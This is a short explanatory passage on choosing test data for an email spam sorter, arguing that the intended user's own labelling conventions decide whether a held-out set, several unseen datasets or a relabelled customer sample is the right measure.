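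Who will use the system determines which test result should decide whether to keep the fixes. If the company that labelled the 1,000 emails will use the email sorter, the held-out emails are the right test of its rule that newsletters are spam. That company wants newsletters in the spam folder, so a poor result on other people's labels is no reason to drop the rule. The same is true of a publisher who wants minimal grammar corrections and tunes a system on a minimal-edit benchmark.

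Showing that the sorter has become better at sorting email in general takes several unseen datasets, because each has its own conventions. For a new customer, a test on a sample of its own emails, labelled by its own rules, is more useful than either result. If that customer shares the first company's rules but receives different kinds of email, the closest substitute for its own sample is one from an unseen dataset, relabelled under those rules.
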